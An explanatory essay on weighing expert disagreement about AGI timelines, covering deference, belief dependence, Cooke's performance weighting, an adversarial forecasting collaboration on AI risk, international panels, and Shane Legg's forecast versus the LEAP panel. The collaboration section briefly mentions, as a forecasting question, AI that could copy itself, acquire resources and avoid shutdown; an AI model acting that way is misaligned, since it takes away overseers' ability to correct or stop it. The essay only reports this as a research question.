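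*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compared five groups, including company leaders, AI researchers and superforecasters, and found that all five had moved their AGI forecasts earlier. Because the groups have such different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than any one group's forecast. But AI forecasters have certainly learned from the same events, and the arrival of ChatGPT probably influenced most of these groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be.

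### Coady's reply

The best-known reply to Goldman is David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006), which accepts that siding with the larger group of experts is often a bad idea but denies that a follower's opinion is always worthless. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the debate by Alves and Posselt, explains his argument with the example of a weather forecaster. The people who repeat her forecasts may know nothing about the weather, but they are good judges of weather forecasters if they trust her because they have seen that she is usually right.

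A careful colleague's deference to a forecaster can make a claim she endorses more probable, even if the colleague never looked at the evidence for it. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a forecaster is reliable. A reliable forecaster endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, while an unreliable one endorses half of each. This forecaster's endorsement raises a claim's probability from 20% to about 32%. The reader then learns that a careful colleague defers to her. If the reader believes this colleague would defer to 90% of reliable forecasters but only 30% of unreliable ones, the chance that she is reliable rises from 50% to 75%, and the probability of the claim rises to about 40%.

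Goldman's formula still holds, but his guru example applies only to readers who already know how reliable the guru is. Readers seldom know how reliable a source on AI is. When an experienced forecaster adopts METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, the forecaster's decision is some evidence that METR does good work, though it isn't a new measurement. Someone who adopts the estimate only because the forecaster did adds no further evidence. Economists call a chain of such decisions an information cascade, and Coady agrees that Goldman's principle points to something important here.

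Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that if you could have predicted with certainty that two experts would agree, their shared opinion should count only as much as one expert's. Barnett imagines that millions of people judge a chicken's sex by how it struts, while one person, Dawn, goes by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time. When Dawn disagrees with the millions about a particular chicken, they are no more likely to be right than she is, because everyone who uses the strut method gets the same answer, even without copying anyone else. Similarly, if a hundred analysts each extend the same benchmark trend, their forecasts should count as one.

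Independence is also not enough to make a group of experts reliable. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, points out that ten identical experts who think for themselves are like one expert who checks the same evidence ten times. A variety of skills and knowledge helps because somebody is then more likely to notice what is wrong with a claim. Discussion can help too, even though it makes the experts' opinions less independent, because one expert may be able to rule out a possibility that another could not. If an engineer, an economist and a test designer agree about AI after a long argument, that is probably better evidence than agreement between three engineers who have never met.

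### Cooke's performance weights

In the 1980s Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by their track records. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of the true answers will be below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest value.

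With 20 questions, the ideal counts are therefore 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose an expert's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so eight answers fall in the two outer ranges, where only two should. Cooke's method compares the expert's shares, s, with the ideal shares, p, by adding up s × ln(s/p) for the four ranges and multiplying the total by twice the number of questions. The result here is about 12.4. Someone whose probabilities were right would do this badly only about 0.6% of the time, so the expert's accuracy score is 0.006. Since anyone can be accurate by giving uselessly wide ranges, the method also rewards narrow ones. Experts with higher combined scores get more weight on the questions the organisers can't answer.

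Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the method were statistically accurate on the test questions.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They weighted each expert by performance on about 80% of a study's test questions, then used the rest to check the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49. They also shuffled the answers among the experts on each panel to see whether luck could explain why some did better than others. The real differences were far too large for luck to explain. Cooke was assessing his own method, but he has published the data.

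Much of the improvement came from how the researchers combined the forecasts. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, and the true number was 200. When the researchers combined the experts' full ranges and then took the middle, they got close to 200, even though they weighted every expert equally. Across all the studies, averaging middle estimates typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with the best-performing weights. A headline that gives only a median date for AGI leaves out the ranges that made these combined forecasts more accurate.

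Organisations have used Cooke's method for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It would be harder to use for AGI. LEAP's settled questions could serve as test questions, but they would mostly measure skill at predicting the next year or two. Test questions for volcanologists are usually much closer to what the volcanologists are being asked to judge.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

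In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow a disagreement about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all of them specialists, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the two groups read and discussed each other's arguments. They also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds.

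According to the institute's 2024 report, the worried group's median probability of a catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

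The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. They also disagreed much less about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The institute concluded that the groups disagreed mostly about how quickly the world can change and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. It had recruited people for their opposing views, so a less committed reader's views might change more after hearing the same arguments.

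### Two international panels

Governments have mostly tried to describe expert disagreement instead of resolving it. After the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, they commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had the final say on its content. The first full edition, published in January 2025, involved 96 experts.

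The second edition, published in February 2026, said that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This is of little use to someone who wants a date, but it shows an official who hears from only one side that people with very different views could agree that all three outcomes are plausible.

The UN's scientific panel has a broader membership. The secretary-general recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and their job is to summarise existing research without recommending policies.

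Wright's argument supports the UN's effort to include people from many countries and disciplines. For a question about dates, Cooke would want panel members chosen for their forecasting records, but neither panel chose its members that way. Bengio sits on both panels, and both rely on much of the same research, so agreement between them shouldn't count as two separate findings.

### Legg's 65% and LEAP's 2050

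On 25 November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, Digg reported. The median expert on the LEAP panel puts the even-chance date at 2050, at least 23 years later than Legg's.

Much of this gap could come from definitions. In an earlier interview, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg described minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. LEAP's definition requires AGI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every desk job. Legg expected full AGI, which could also compose symphonies and develop new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. LEAP's standard seems to fall between the two, so Legg would probably expect AI to meet it by about 2033.

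LEAP also limits the system's cost to five times that of human labour, which could add a little more time. If prices fell tenfold a year, a system that cost 500 times as much as human labour would take two years to meet that limit. So on Legg's view of progress, definitions account for up to about eight of the 23 years.

Differences in definition could explain much more of the disagreement if LEAP's experts expect a longer wait between the two kinds of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Many panelists evidently expect very capable AI soon and a long delay before it can do every desk job. The AGI question didn't ask about minimal AGI, so their date for it could be 2030 or 2045. A footnote in the institute's article also describes AGI as beating top human performance on most non-physical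 work, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the date by 10 to 15 years.

Legg also has evidence that most panelists lack, because he can see Google's unreleased models. LEAP's median expert gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 3% by the end of 2027. If Legg and the panel defined AGI the same way, his odds for that date would be about 60 times as high. Private evidence alone would justify that gap only if he had seen something 60 times as likely to appear when AGI is about to arrive as when it isn't.

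Legg's earlier forecasts suggest that what he has seen at Google has mostly confirmed what he already thought. In 2009, before DeepMind existed, he published a forecast that put the most likely date for AGI in the mid-2020s and the average at about 2028, according to Aigazine. In the interview that The Decoder describes, he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. His estimate has since risen to 65%, which less than doubles the odds.

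Public news may account for more of the gap. LEAP's survey closed in May, six months before Legg spoke. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis during those months. The panelists would probably give earlier dates now, as published researchers did after ChatGPT appeared.

Legg's interests probably explain less. He works for a company that profits from excitement about AI, and people associate him with a forecast of 2028. Todd's rule for company leaders, which turns six months into six to 18, could stretch Legg's 13 months to as much as 39, a delay of about two years, to early 2030.

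Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years, which Kanchwala reports, adds some support to Legg's. But the two men founded a company together and see many of the same models, so it would have been easy to predict that both would expect AGI soon. They also don't agree entirely, since Hassabis's definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, which Legg expected somewhat later than Hassabis now does.

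LEAP's experts aren't fully independent either. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, averaging n experts is only as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 250 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five. So the panel deserves more weight than one person, but nowhere near 250 times as much. The correlation doesn't explain why the dates differ.

Track records suggest earlier dates than the panel's. LEAP's experts expected METR's time horizon to double about every seven months, but the more accurate trend was closer to four. If they have overestimated the wait for AGI by the same factor, their 24-year estimate falls to about 14 years, which gives 2040. Including the median expert's 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century moves the adjusted date to about 2044. This correction is crude because AGI may depend on obstacles that the time horizon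 doesn't measure. It also overlaps with the effect of recent news, so subtracting both in full would double-count the overlap.

Legg's 2009 forecast is impressive for its age, but nobody can score it yet. People are also sharing it now because it looks good, while many other forecasts from 2009 have been forgotten.

After these adjustments, Legg's date for LEAP's kind of AGI is probably in the first half of the 2030s, and the panel's is in the early 2040s. The remaining gap of about a decade seems to be a real disagreement about how long AI will take to go from doing most people's ordinary cognitive tasks to doing the hardest parts of every profession. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to find out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. This disagreement seems to be mostly about theories, so more facts about current models may not resolve it quickly.

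A non-specialist could reasonably treat minimal AGI within a few years as a serious possibility, give it a lower probability than Legg's 65%, and regard 2050 as probably too late for LEAP's version. People can prepare without deciding which forecast is right. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts say will explode. Few passengers would board, even though most of the experts don't predict an explosion. Legg's forecast can be scored in January 2028 if he specifies beforehand which tasks count as the ones most people typically perform.
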